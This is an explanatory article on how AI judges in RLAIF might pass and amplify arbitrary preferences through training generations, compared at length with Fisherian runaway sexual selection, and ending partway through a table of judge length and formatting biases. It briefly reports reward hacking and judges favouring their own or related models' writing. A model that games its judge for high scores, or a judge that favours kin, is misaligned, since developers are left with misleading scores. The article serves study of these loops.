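# Feedback loops when models trained on AI preferences inherit the judge's quirks

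## How one model is trained on another model's preferences

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) trains a language model using a second model's judgments, instead of a person's, about which answers are better. The second model, which compares or scores the answers, is called the judge, and the first is called the trained model. Developers turned to AI judges because human comparisons are slow and expensive to collect.

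A judge model can have arbitrary preferences, such as scoring long answers above equally good short ones or favouring its own phrasing. Training on its verdicts can pass these preferences to another model, which may later become a judge itself or have a successor that does. The preferences could then grow with each round of training, as arbitrary mating preferences can over generations in evolutionary biology. How plausible this is depends first on how the training works.

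### What preference training adds

Pretraining, the first stage, teaches a model to predict the next word across a large body of text. The resulting model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates this with the pretrained Llama 3.1 405B, which completed "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush's name and then continued with the governor of Florida, gambling legislation and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, gave the name and the dates of his two terms and stopped.

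That further training usually starts with example answers, which the model learns to imitate word by word. Preference training comes afterwards and uses whole answers, including ones the model should learn to avoid. According to Lambert, it mainly changes style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. A judge's arbitrary preferences can influence these qualities most, because there is no correct tone to check an answer against.

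### From prompt to verdict

A round of training begins with a batch of prompts. The model being trained writes two or more answers to each prompt, and the answers differ because it chooses its words partly at random. The judge then receives each prompt with its answers and some instructions.

The judge can be asked to choose between two answers. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, a study from Google, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) asked the judge to reply "1" or "2" and recorded the probability it assigned to each. A split of 0.6 to 0.4 counts as a mild preference, and the training preserves how mild it is. Because the order of the answers can affect the judge's choice, the researchers presented every pair in both orders and averaged the results.

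A judge can also score one answer at a time. In the same study, the judge rated each answer from 1 to 10, and the researchers averaged the ten numbers, weighting each by the probability the judge gave it. If the judge put half its probability on 7 and half on 8, the answer scored 7.5.

A rubric breaks the verdict into criteria for a particular prompt. Lambert reproduces a rubric of ten criteria for a request to suggest obscure artifacts for a museum exhibition. One criterion requires exactly five artifacts, and another calls for language that stimulates curiosity. The judge has much more latitude in applying the second than the first. Often a model writes the rubric too, so a model's preferences can affect the process before any answer exists.

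### From verdict to changed model

The classic route from verdicts to training runs through a reward model, which is a model trained on preference data to give each answer a single score. As Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, explain, developers usually assume that the chance of answer A beating answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

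When two answers have equal scores, the predicted chance that the judge prefers either one is 50 percent. A one-point lead raises an answer's chance to about 73 percent, and a two-point lead raises it to about 88 percent. Developers train the reward model so that these predictions match the judge's verdicts as closely as possible. In the reinforcement learning that follows, the trained model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and small changes to the trained model's parameters make high-scoring answers more likely.

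A reward model trained on a model's early answers becomes outdated as that model changes, because it must then score answers unlike any in its data. Lee and colleagues avoided this by using the judge's 1-to-10 score directly as the reward. Human raters preferred the resulting summaries 60 percent of the time over summaries from a model trained with the same judge through a reward model. But this method requires calling the judge for every answer during training.

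Both routes need to limit how far training moves the model. Without a limit, reinforcement learning pushes the trained model towards whatever answers score highest, however odd. Developers therefore subtract from the score a penalty for departing from a reference model, typically a frozen copy of the trained model from the start of the round. The penalty compares the probabilities that the two models assign to the same answer, and it rises as the trained model favours answers that the reference model would rarely give. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and without the penalty the answers can narrow to a few high-scoring ones.

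The strength of the penalty, written β, matters a great deal. With the penalty in place, the best possible trained model gives each answer a probability proportional to

(probability under the reference model) × e^(score / β)

If two answers are equally likely under the reference model and one scores a point higher, full optimisation with β at 1 makes the higher-scoring answer about 2.7 times as likely as the other. With β at 0.5 the factor is 7.4, and with β at 0.1 it exceeds 22,000. With a weak penalty, one round of training can therefore turn a slight preference into near-universal behaviour.

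Some developers also update the reference model during training. The training objective in the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), from Moonshot AI, measures how far the model has moved from its previous version, which wrote the latest batch of answers. This limits how much the model can change in each step, but not how much it can change over many steps.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches the same goal without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues took the formula that gives the best trained model's probabilities in terms of the scores and solved it for the scores. An answer's implied score is β times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the trained model to its probability under the reference model. (A further term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when comparing two answers to the same prompt.) DPO takes pairs of preferred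 and rejected answers and adjusts the trained model so that its implied scores rank them correctly, with the largest adjustments for the pairs it ranks most wrongly.

In theory, then, DPO and the reward-model route have the same target, as *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) also points out. Switching from one to the other does not remove a bias from the verdicts.

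### Origins, 2022 and 2023

The name RLAIF comes from Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022). The researchers wanted to train an assistant to be harmless without human labels for harm. They first had a model criticise and rewrite its own harmful replies, then trained it on the rewrites. The resulting model wrote pairs of replies to prompts designed to provoke harm, and a judge chose between them under one of 16 written principles, drawn at random for each pair. The researchers mixed 182,831 of these AI comparisons with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, fitted a reward model to the mixture and ran reinforcement learning against it. Crowdworkers rated the result as more harmless than models trained on human feedback alone.

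In that work, when the judge reasoned step by step before choosing, its verdicts were nearly certain, and the trained model learned to give more extreme replies. The model behaved better when the researchers limited the judge's probabilities to between 40 and 60 percent. When they trained it for too long, it began adding boilerplate such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies to provocative prompts. One of the principles was to prefer what a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would say, and continued training may have turned a reasonable preference for warmth into a formula.

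Lee and colleagues made the first direct comparison between training on AI feedback and training on human feedback. On summarisation, human raters preferred the model trained on AI feedback to the starting model 71 percent of the time, and preferred the model trained on human feedback to the starting model 73 percent of the time. On helpful dialogue the figures were 63 and 64 percent, and neither gap was statistically significant. The model trained on AI feedback did better on harmlessness, with raters finding 88 percent of its replies harmless, compared with 76 percent for the model trained on human feedback and 64 percent for the starting model.

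Models that tie in overall preference can still have different habits. The researchers noticed that several summaries from the AI-feedback model ended with "How do I get over this?" even though the original post contained no such question. The model trained on human feedback seemed more likely to invent facts. A blind check of 70 examples found no significant difference in accuracy, coverage or coherence, but it was too small to show whether either pattern was general. The researchers warn that RLAIF may transfer a judge's biases and amplify them.

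### AI feedback in 2025 and 2026

Lambert says RLAIF has since become a default method. By his figures for 2026, one human preference label costs a dollar or more, and an AI label less than a cent. His rule of thumb is that human data has high noise and low bias, while AI data has the reverse. This difference matters in a feedback loop because averaging over many verdicts reduces noise but not bias. He also notes that companies still value human data as a competitive advantage. Xia and colleagues argue that simply mixing a little human data into a large stock of AI verdicts does not in general correct the judge's bias and may even reinforce it.

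Developers now combine AI feedback with automatic checks. In the *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026), Moonshot describes using rule-based rewards for tasks with a verifiable solution. For general tasks, it uses generative reward models, which are language models that write out an evaluation instead of only giving a number. These models assess chat, coding, search and artifact creation on qualities such as helpfulness, level of detail and aesthetic appeal. Moonshot uses several alternative rubrics to limit reward hacking, where a model earns high scores without the quality the scores should measure.

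DeepSeek trains a separate specialist model for each field with its own reward models, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). It then trains a single model to match all the specialists. This gives the final model a second way to pick up a habit that a specialist learned from its reward model.

### Fixed, refreshed and inherited judges

Whether a liking can grow over many rounds depends on what happens to the judge between them.

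A judge can stay fixed while the model it grades is trained. *Rubricon* (2026), a study of automatically written rubrics, trained Qwen3.5-9B on 1,204 health prompts and used a separate model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, for all the grading. Although the final test used rubrics written by experts, Flash-Lite graded that too, so any leniency it had towards some kind of phrasing could have raised scores in both training and testing.

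A fixed judge may still be closely related to the model being trained. In one experiment, Lee and colleagues used the same model as the judge and as the starting point for training. The judge stayed frozen while the trained copy changed, so nothing the copy learned could change how the judge evaluated responses.

A refreshed judge is retrained between rounds on evidence from outside the loop, such as human labels or test results. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* describes a judge of this kind for open-ended tasks. Moonshot keeps updating it on answers to tasks with checkable solutions, expecting better judgment there to carry over to tasks such as creative writing. That expectation is weak for arbitrary preferences, because no check can settle whether an essay is too flattering, whereas checking sums can correct a judge that misreads arithmetic.

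Kimi K2 ranks its own answers, so this judge is also inherited, meaning that it is, or descends from, a model trained in an earlier round of the same loop. *AudioRSI* (2026) describes a smaller example, a model that answers questions about sound recordings. A copy of the model compares the model's reasoning with a reference line of reasoning, and the reward combines the result with a separate term for the correct final answer. *DeepSeek V4 Arch Train* (2026), a summary of DeepSeek's design, describes a similar arrangement in a frontier system, where the model under training acts as its own reward model on tasks that are hard to verify.

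A developer's new model can also inherit quirks from its previous one. According to the *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report*, Moonshot drew example answers for Kimi K2.5 partly from Kimi K2, and used Kimi K2 to check the new model's answers to visual puzzles. Checking puzzle answers leaves little room for taste, but Kimi K2 still influenced its successor's training.

*DRACO* (2026) compared rubrics written by GPT-5.4 with those written by Qwen3.6-27B, the model being trained. Qwen wrote 3.8 criteria per attempt, while GPT-5.4 wrote 5.1. Most of Qwen's criteria resembled something on GPT-5.4's list, but Qwen missed most of that list. A model that judges itself may therefore overlook faults that an outside judge would penalise.

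### Quirk, amplification and runaway

A quirk is a judge's systematic preference, or a model's habit, that does not reflect the quality the developers want. For example, a judge has a quirk if it systematically prefers the longer of two equally good answers, but not if it rewards length only when a question needs a long answer.

Amplification means that a quirk becomes stronger or more frequent from one generation to the next, where each generation is a model trained with the outputs or verdicts of an earlier one. Runaway is amplification that sustains itself because the preference grows along with the trait it favours. Researchers are deliberately trying to build loops of this kind. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) defines self-improvement as an automated process in which each round "depends on and amplifies prior results". The definition is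 meant to describe growing ability, but it does not exclude quirks.

A quirk might be copied from judge to model, grow to a limit, or grow in a way that reinforces itself. Suppose a model ends 10 percent of its answers with an offer of further help, and its judge slightly favours such answers. If training only copies the quirk, the model might come to match the judge's own rate of, say, 30 percent, and its descendants would stay there. If the quirk grows to a limit, successive generations might reach 30, 40, 45 and 47 percent, each gain smaller than the last. In a runaway, a model that makes the offer more often also favours it more strongly when used as a judge. Its verdicts then push the next model harder towards making the offer, and the judge descended from that model favours the offer more strongly still.

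The rate of a habit alone cannot show whether a feedback loop is a runaway, meaning that the judge's preference for the habit grows from one generation to the next. No habit can appear in more than 100 percent of answers, so its rate must level off even in a runaway. A researcher therefore has to measure the judge's preference in every generation as well as the model's habit. A fixed judge's preference cannot grow, so this kind of runaway is impossible, although the habit may still become much more common.

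## How a mating preference can run away, and what stops it

Biologists have debated for more than a century whether a mating preference can grow along with the trait it favours. The usual examples are ornaments such as the peacock's train, which seem useless for survival but attract mates. Charles Darwin explained such ornaments by sexual selection, in which some males win more mates than others, but he largely took the females' preference for them as given. In 1915, and again in 1930, the geneticist Ronald Fisher argued that the preference evolves too, and that ornament and preference can push each other to extremes.

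### Fisher's argument

Suppose males differ in tail length, females differ in how strongly they prefer long tails, and both differences are partly genetic. A female with a strong preference will tend to mate with a long-tailed male. Their offspring tend to inherit genes for both traits, though sons show only the long tail and daughters only the preference. Over generations, genes for long tails and genes for preferring them come to occur in the same animals more often than they would by chance.

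Because of this association, selection on tails also changes the preference. Females that choose long-tailed males are incidentally choosing carriers of the preference (Day, 2000, *Sexual selection and the evolution of costly female preferences*), so when these males win more mates, the preference genes become more common along with the tail genes. The stronger average preference then gives long-tailed males a bigger advantage in the next generation. Fisher expected tail length and preference to increase together, faster and faster, until the harm to survival stopped them.

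The argument starts with an existing preference, which Fisher suggested might have been useful at first, as Lande and Arnold (1985) recount in *Evolution of Mating Preference and Sexual Dimorphism*. If males with slightly longer tails survived better, females who preferred them would have healthier sons, and the preference would spread. Once it was common, the preference could become harmful by driving tails past the length that was best for survival.

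Fisher made his argument in words, without working out a model. According to Mead and Arnold's *Quantitative genetic models of sexual selection* (2004), theorists could not confirm that a runaway was possible until Russell Lande published a mathematical model in 1981.

### Lande's model

Lande treated the ornament and the preference as traits that, like height, vary continuously and depend on many genes. His model tracks the average size of the ornament among males, z, and the average strength of the preference among females, y.

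In the model, every female mates, and males contribute only genes to their offspring. A female therefore has the same number of offspring whichever male she chooses, so no selection acts directly on her preference. The average preference changes only because preference genes occur together with ornament genes.

Two quantities describe the inheritance:

- G is the genetic variance of the ornament, or how much males differ in it because of genes they can pass on.
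- B is the genetic covariance between ornament and preference, or how strongly genes for large ornaments and genes for strong preferences occur together.

Mead and Arnold describe how a researcher could estimate B. The researcher breeds a series of males, then calculates the average ornament of each male's sons and the average preference of his daughters. If the males whose sons have large ornaments also have choosy daughters, B is positive.

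The total strength of selection on the ornament is β, a standard symbol that has nothing to do with the penalty β in preference training. In each generation,

change in z = ½Gβ

change in y = ½Bβ

The factor of ½ appears because selection acts only on males, who supply half the genes of the next generation. The equation for y expresses Fisher's idea that the females' preference changes in proportion to the selection on males.

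Mate choice and natural selection both contribute to β:

β = b·y − c(z − θ)

Here θ is the ornament size that is best for survival, b is the strength of mate choice and c is the strength of natural selection. A stronger preference pushes ornament size up. Natural selection pulls it back towards θ, and the pull grows with the distance from θ.

This form of β fits two kinds of preference. A female with an open-ended preference always favours a larger ornament over a smaller one. A female with a relative preference favours males whose ornaments exceed the current average by an amount y.

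### The condition for runaway

The ornament stops changing when β is zero, which happens when

y = (c/b)(z − θ)

This equation describes a line of resting points, which biologists call the line of equilibria. For any ornament size, some strength of preference balances natural selection.

Whether a population off the line moves towards it or away from it depends on what happens to β. Mate choice adds b times the change in y, and natural selection subtracts c times the change in z:

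change in β = b(½Bβ) − c(½Gβ) = ½(bB − cG)β

If bB is smaller than cG, selection weakens in every generation and the population settles on the line. If bB is larger, selection makes itself stronger. A runaway therefore needs

B/G > c/b

The ratio B/G is how much the average preference rises for each unit of increase in the ornament. The ratio c/b is how much the preference would have to rise to offset the extra pull of natural selection. In a runaway, B/G is greater than c/b. In AI training, the counterpart of B/G is how much the next judge's liking for a habit rises when the habit becomes more common in the model.

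If G = 1, b = 0.1 and c = 0.05, the threshold c/b is 0.5. With B = 0.3, the bracket bB − cG is −0.02, and β shrinks by 1 percent a generation. With B = 0.8, the bracket is 0.03, and β grows by 1.5 percent a generation, doubling about every 47 generations. The table shows what happens when the ornament starts at the survival optimum, defined as zero, and the average preference starts at 1.

| Generation | Ornament (B = 0.3) | Preference (B = 0.3) | Ornament (B = 0.8) | Preference (B = 0.8) |
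|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 50 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 3.7 | 3.9 |
| 100 | 3.2 | 2.0 | 11.4 | 10.2 |
| 200 | 4.3 | 2.3 | 62.1 | 50.7 |

In both cases the ornament and the preference grow for all 200 generations, but the steps get smaller when B is 0.3 and larger when B is 0.8. An observer who knew only that both traits had increased by generation 50 could not tell which population was running away.

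Runaway also depends on the kind of preference. A female with an absolute preference has a fixed ideal, such as a tail of 20 centimetres, and likes longer tails less. As the average male approaches that ideal, her choices select less strongly for longer tails, so the preference must rise faster to keep selection going. This raises the threshold from c/b to c/b + 1, which is 1.5 in the example, so even the population with B = 0.8 settles down. Hall, Kirkpatrick and West (2000), in *Runaway Sexual Selection When Female Preferences Are Directly Selected*, likewise found that open-ended preferences are especially prone to runaway, while absolute preferences need very large differences between females to run away.

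Lande and Arnold asked whether natural selection on females could prevent a runaway. Females often have a reduced version of the male ornament, because many of the same genes affect both sexes, and natural selection acts on that version too. When the preference has separate genes, this selection on females slows a runaway but doesn't change the condition for it.

### Exaggeration without runaway

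When B is 0.3, the ornament settles 5 units above the survival optimum and the preference settles at 2.5. The ornament then harms males' survival, and females have a stronger preference than they started with, even though the process slowed from the first generation onward. An extravagant ornament is therefore not enough to show that a runaway took place.

Mead and Arnold found that every model of this family they reviewed allowed both stable and runaway outcomes. They thought stable outcomes might be the most common in nature, because those outcomes require less extreme genetic values.

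A stable line also allows populations to diverge by chance. In a finite population, luck affects which animals breed, so the averages shift slightly from one generation to the next, a process called genetic drift. If drift moves a population off the line, selection brings it back, but not necessarily to the same point, and nothing opposes movement along the line.

Uyeda, Arnold and colleagues (2009), in *Drift Promotes Speciation by Sexual Selection*, simulated this process with absolute preferences. For each of 324 combinations of settings, they followed 10,000 pairs of populations that started out identical, with the ornament at its survival optimum, and calculated how readily females of one population would accept males of the other. Some pairs became substantially isolated within a thousand generations, even with effective population sizes of 1,000 or more. In many pairs, isolation rose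 and fell repeatedly.

How far drift carries a population depends on how close it is to the runaway threshold. In Lande's approximation, the variance between populations grows in proportion to

time / (population size × (threshold − B/G)²)

If the gap between B/G and the threshold is a fifth as wide, the variance is 25 times as large, other things being equal. A population just short of a runaway can therefore end up with an extreme ornament by chance, and the same process could make the ornament smaller in another population.

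### Kirkpatrick's two-gene model

In 1982 Mark Kirkpatrick reached related conclusions with a much simpler genetic model. One gene determines whether a male has the ornament (version T) or not (t), and another determines whether a female prefers it (P) or not (p). T reduces a male's chance of surviving to mate. P makes a female more likely to mate with a T male than with a t male.

In this model the ornament can spread only if enough females carry the preference. Suppose that T reduces survival by 10 percent and that P females are twice as likely to accept a T male as a t male. When T is rare and a fraction f of females carry P, a T male leaves 0.9 × (1 + f) times as many offspring as a t male. That number exceeds 1 only if f is above about 11 percent, and below that frequency T dies out.

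Veller, Muralidhar and Haig (2020), in *On the logic of Fisherian sexual selection*, simulated a version in which each animal has two copies of every gene. The ornament allele, T, started at 5 percent in all their runs. When the preference allele, P, started at 25 percent, T spread through the whole population, and when P started at 15 percent, T disappeared. Even when T spread, P rose only a little and then stopped, because once every male has the ornament, a preference for it doesn't affect who mates. When T and t could mutate into each other, some males always lacked the ornament, and P kept spreading for thousands of generations.

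Simulations by Veller and colleagues also show that one generation of mate choice is enough to create an association between ornament and preference. A male with the ornament is disproportionately likely to have had a choosy mother and an ornamented father, and so to have inherited P from her and T from him. When the researchers repeatedly removed the other kind of association, in which T and P come from the same parent, the preference still spread, though more slowly.

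Mead and Arnold point out that two-gene models cannot produce a true runaway, because the ornament is either present or absent and each P female has the same fixed preference. Kirkpatrick's model shows how an ornament that harms survival can take over a population, but an ornament and a preference can both keep growing only if they vary continuously, as in Lande's model.

### When choosing has a cost

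Lande assumed that females lose nothing by being choosy. In practice a female may spend time and energy searching, or risk meeting predators on the way. Suppose that selection against the preference has strength k·y, where k is the cost per unit of preference, and let H be the genetic variance of the preference. The equations become

change in z = ½(Gβ − Bky)

change in y = ½(Bβ − Hky)

Unless the genes for ornament and preference are perfectly correlated, both changes can be zero only when β and y are both zero, which puts the ornament back at θ. For any k above zero, the line of equilibria therefore shrinks to a single point with no average preference and no exaggeration. Day describes the same result for earlier models of Fisher's process and calls it surprising that it holds however small the cost is. Even a slight cost slowly moves a population along the former line to that point.

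But a small cost does not prevent a runaway from starting. With the cost included, departures from the equilibrium grow when

bB > cG + kH

In the earlier example with B = 0.8, and with H set at 1, only a penalty of at least 0.03 per unit of preference stops the runaway. A penalty of 0.001 would remove a stable exaggeration over many generations but would hardly affect a runaway already under way.

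In later models, exaggeration can last even when being choosy lowers the chooser's fitness. In Day's own model, a species is spread across space, and the best ornament size for survival varies from place to place. Choosiness then evolves easily despite the lost fitness. Exaggeration can also last if most mutations shrink the ornament, as they might if it is complicated to build. Mate choice then has to keep favoring larger ornaments just to hold their size steady, and this indirectly benefits the preference, which can offset the fitness lost by choosing.

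Costs can also produce cycles. In some models, natural selection barely affects the ornament near its optimum but becomes severe further away. The pull c is then too weak near the optimum to prevent a runaway, but strong enough to halt it at some larger size. At that point the cost of choosing begins to matter, and the preference slowly declines. When the preference is too weak to maintain the large ornament, the ornament shrinks quickly. Mead and Arnold describe populations in such models alternating endlessly between exaggeration and reduction. They suggest this could help explain why related species of newts and jumping spiders have such varied ornaments.

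### Runaway without a genetic correlation

In Lande's model the preference rises only because its genes are associated with those for the ornament. Bailey and Moore (2012), in *Runaway Sexual Selection Without Genetic Correlations*, added another route, in which females can adjust their preferences to the males around them. They call the strength of this adjustment Ψ (psi). If Ψ is 0.4, a female's preference rises by 0.4 units for each one-unit increase in the ornaments she encounters. A negative Ψ means exposure to larger ornaments makes females less choosy.

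When the average ornament grows by ½Gβ, the average preference now rises for two reasons:

change in y = ½Bβ + Ψ(½Gβ)

Repeating the earlier derivation gives a new condition for runaway:

B/G + Ψ > c/b

With B at zero and Ψ at 0.8, growth in the example is 1.5 percent a generation, the same as with B at 0.8 and no social effect. Genes still have to pass on the ornament, but the preference can grow through experience alone. This version is therefore the most relevant to AI judges, whose preferences come from training. The two routes can also work together. In the example, neither Ψ = 0.4 nor B = 0.3 is enough to cause a runaway by itself, but together they exceed the threshold.

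The field cricket *Teleogryllus oceanicus* shows how such an effect could arise. In some populations, many males have a wing mutation that makes them silent, so females there grow up hearing less song. Experiments have shown that the songs a female hears affect which males she later accepts. Bailey and Moore cite estimates of Ψ for this species that range from about −0.6 in one population to 0.4 in another, so social experience could encourage a runaway in some populations and suppress it in others.

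A social effect could also start the process. If natural selection slightly favours longer tails, tails lengthen, and if Ψ is positive, the preference for long tails strengthens before any genetic association exists. This provides a mechanism for Fisher's proposal that natural selection first drew attention to "certain conspicuous points".

Bailey and Moore knew of only three studies that had estimated Ψ for mate choice. They also treated Ψ as a constant. If females stop responding once ornaments exceed a certain size, Ψ will fall as the ornament grows, and the runaway may end even if larger ornaments don't reduce survival.

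Runaway evolution doesn't require choosy females either. In *Runaway evolution from male‐male competition*, Moore, McGlothlin and Wolf (2021) modelled males that fight over mates and judge rivals by a signal such as horn size. Males become less aggressive when they face a larger signal, so males with large signals win more contests. If signal size reflects body size, selection for larger signals also produces larger bodies. Larger bodies make opponents more dangerous, which makes a signal that deters them more useful.

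The equations have the same structure as Lande's, with average body size in place of the preference. The signal can run away only if body size rises quickly enough with it to outweigh natural selection against large signals. This cannot happen if the signal carries no information about body size. Moore and colleagues conclude that in all such runaways, the source of the selection evolves along with the trait.

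### How much of this happens in nature

Testing Lande's condition in a wild population requires measuring B, G, the strength of natural selection on the ornament and the strength of mate choice. In *The evolution of phenotypes and genetic parameters under preferential mating*, Roff and Fairbairn (2014) wrote that they knew of no study that had tried to measure all the key quantities in one species.

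The association between ornament and preference has received the most attention. In several experiments, researchers bred guppies, sticklebacks, stalk-eyed flies and other animals for a male ornament and found that female preferences changed as well. These results support the central step of Fisher's argument, but they do not show that B was large enough for a runaway.

Roff and Fairbairn found only four estimates of the genetic correlation between ornament and preference from studies that measured both on the same scale. A correlation of 0 means no association, and 1 means a perfect one.

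| Species | Genetic correlation | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Collared flycatcher (first study) | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| Collared flycatcher (second study) | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Wax moth | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Texas ground cricket | 0.51 | 0.17 |

The flycatcher estimates are too imprecise to distinguish a moderate correlation from none. Bailey and Moore also list jungle fowl and the fruit fly *Drosophila montana* among the species in which researchers found a weaker correlation than expected, or none.

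These figures translate into Lande's condition through the formula

B/G = correlation × √(H/G)

If the preference and the ornament have equal genetic variance, a correlation of 0.2 between them gives a B/G of 0.2. A runaway then requires mate choice to be more than five times as strong as natural selection. If preferences are absolute, the threshold for B/G is always above 1, so with the same correlation the preference would need more than 25 times the genetic variance of the ornament. Roff and Fairbairn could find only one estimate of that ratio, 0.11 for the collared flycatcher, and they doubted the method behind it.

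To see what correlations mate choice could produce, Roff and Fairbairn simulated populations of 10,000 animals, usually for 10,000 generations. 100 genes affected the ornament and another 100 affected the preference, so any correlation had to come from mate choice. Each female inspected at most 5, 20 or 100 males, whereas Lande had assumed that she could consider every male in the population. Real females seem to inspect even fewer. The median was about three males across 20 species for which Roff and Fairbairn found data.

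With absolute preferences, the genetic correlation stayed below 0.2 in 87 to 99 percent of setting combinations, depending on how the females searched. It came close to 1 only when very choosy females could inspect 100 males and preferences varied much more than ornaments. No population with absolute preferences ran away, which agrees with Lande's equations.

With relative preferences, by contrast, every population ran away as predicted when there was no natural selection on the ornament. The average ornament moved about 167 standard deviations from its starting point, while the average preference moved only about 3. This happens because a relative preference shifts with the population average. Females who always want a tail one centimetre longer than average keep selecting for longer tails even if their preference never changes. Roff and Fairbairn count this as runaway, but most of the movement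 came from this constant selection rather than from a preference that grew stronger.

Lande's equations were less accurate when natural selection was added. Runaway never occurred when females could inspect up to 5 males, although the equations predicted it for the choosiest females. When females could inspect up to 20 or 100, runaway occurred in every run, far more often than predicted. The ornament moved so far from its survival optimum that more than 99 percent of males died before mating, and the researchers stopped the runs because extinction was certain. They regard this as a flaw in the model. A real female who could hardly find an acceptable male would reproduce much less if she were choosy, so selection would weaken her preference.

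Roff and Fairbairn conclude that rapid joint evolution of ornaments and preferences is unlikely in most natural populations. They think it is most likely in species such as the black grouse, whose males display together at sites called leks, where females can compare many of them. The low correlations in their simulations support this conclusion only for preferences that spread through genes alone. They left out the kind of social adjustment Bailey and Moore describe, which could raise the preference even if the correlation were zero.

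### Arbitrary ornaments or good genes

Even if full runaways are rare, many ornaments could be arbitrary, because a stable line of equilibria also allows preferences for traits that signal nothing useful. The ornithologist Richard Prum has argued that biologists should make this their null hypothesis, the explanation they accept until evidence rules it out, and he calls it the Lande–Kirkpatrick null model. A researcher who thinks that a bright tail advertises good health would then have to show that it does, and couldn't use females' preference for the tail as evidence, because the null model predicts that preference too.

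The main alternative is the good-genes account, in which females prefer ornaments that indicate a male's health or vigour and so gain fitter offspring. In one version, an ornament is a reliable sign because it is too great a burden for weak males. In another, bright ornaments show resistance to parasites.

The evidence that a peacock's train signals good genes is mixed, according to *Darwin Versus Wallace* (Davis and Arnocky, 2022). Some studies found that males with more eyespots on their trains mated more often, were healthier and had larger offspring that survived better. Other work found too little variation in eyespot number among feral peacocks to explain differences in mating success. One study linked longer trains to better results on some measures of immune function and worse results on others. The train also does not seem to slow the bird down, which weakens the claim that only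 a strong male can bear the burden. Davis and Arnocky describe the evidence for good genes across species as equivocal.

Supporters of the good-genes account can reply that both accounts can be true. Perhaps only healthy males can grow an ornament that Fisher's process has already made extravagant, so females who prefer it would gain healthy offspring as well as attractive sons. Mead and Arnold agree that the accounts are compatible, and argue that wherever good genes matter, Fisher's process is almost certainly at work too. They also report an argument that the good-genes effect is usually small, because it depends on the link between preference and ornament and the link between ornament and overall fitness, and weakness in either reduces it.

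Prum's null model assumes that no selection acts on preferences. In its simplest form, if choosing a mate lowers the chooser's fitness at all, the exaggeration the model is meant to explain eventually disappears. If choosing usually lowers fitness, a long-lasting ornament needs some further explanation, which could be good genes but could also be biased mutation or variation across a species' range. Some theorists reply that animals can evolve ways of choosing that avoid most of this loss. When Mead and Arnold reviewed the field in 2004, they found no measurements of how strongly selection acts on preferences in any species.

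## The quirks of AI judges and their bias toward related models

Fisher's process starts with females that already favour long tails, and a runaway in AI training would likewise have to start with a judge that has an arbitrary preference. Researchers have measured many such preferences in AI judges, and some of these are weaker in newer judges. However, judges still favour their own writing and that of related models, and this bias matters most for a feedback loop.

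### How researchers test a judge

Researchers usually test an AI judge for bias by changing something that should not affect which of two answers is better, then checking whether the verdict changes. In *Justice or Prejudice?*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark called CALM that applies this method to twelve biases. To test for a preference for length, they had a language model pad the worse answer without adding information, then checked whether the judge switched to it. In other tests, they attached an invented citation to the worse answer or told the judge that 90 percent of people preferred it.

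A judge can also change its verdict by chance when given the same question twice. To account for this, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, sent each unchanged question twice and subtracted the changes that occurred by chance. They counted a judge as biased only if they were confident that the cue had affected more than 5% of verdicts. They ran nine of CALM's tests and three of their own on two judges from 2024 and five from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. The 2026 judges hardly ever changed their verdicts when the two answers swapped places.

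Cheaper judges did worse. The same researchers tested eight typed decision models, which give a probability for each option instead of writing text. These models cost about a thirty-seventh as much as the 2026 language models. Each was biased in at least three of the twelve tests, and all eight were sensitive to the order of the answers. When the researchers rewrote the better answer in an emotional tone, the accuracy of a typical decision model fell from 99 to 42 percent. A developer who needs millions of verdicts may be tempted to use one of these models, which could bring back biases that the best language models have mostly lost.

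### Position

To test for position bias, researchers show a judge the same two answers in both orders. Small and older judges often change their verdict when the order changes. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), Llama 3 8B gave inconsistent verdicts on 76 percent of pairs, compared with 25 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges and measured how often each chose the first answer. The rate differed from 50 percent by 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.6, 8.3 for GPT-5.4 and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. Qwen 3 8B still gave almost identical verdicts when it saw the same pairs again in the same order, so a judge can be both consistent and biased.

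The size of the bias also depends on the task. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a gap of only 4.1 points in that study, which used chat answers. When it compared summaries in *BayesJudge* (2026), its verdict changed with their order in 908 cases, and in 794 of these it chose whichever summary came second.

Position bias is less of a concern for a feedback loop than the other quirks, because a model cannot change where its answer appears by writing it differently. Averaging the judge's verdicts from both orders of the answers, as Lee and colleagues did, also removes most of the effect.

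### Length and formatting

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested for length and formatting bias with pairs of answers that an unbiased judge should call a tie. In the length test, one answer was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. In the formatting test, both answers had the same content, one in plain prose and the other in markdown, the code that produces headings, bold text and lists. The scores below are the share of verdicts for the longer or formatted answer minus the share for the other one.

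| Judge | Preference for longer answers | Preference for formatted answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |

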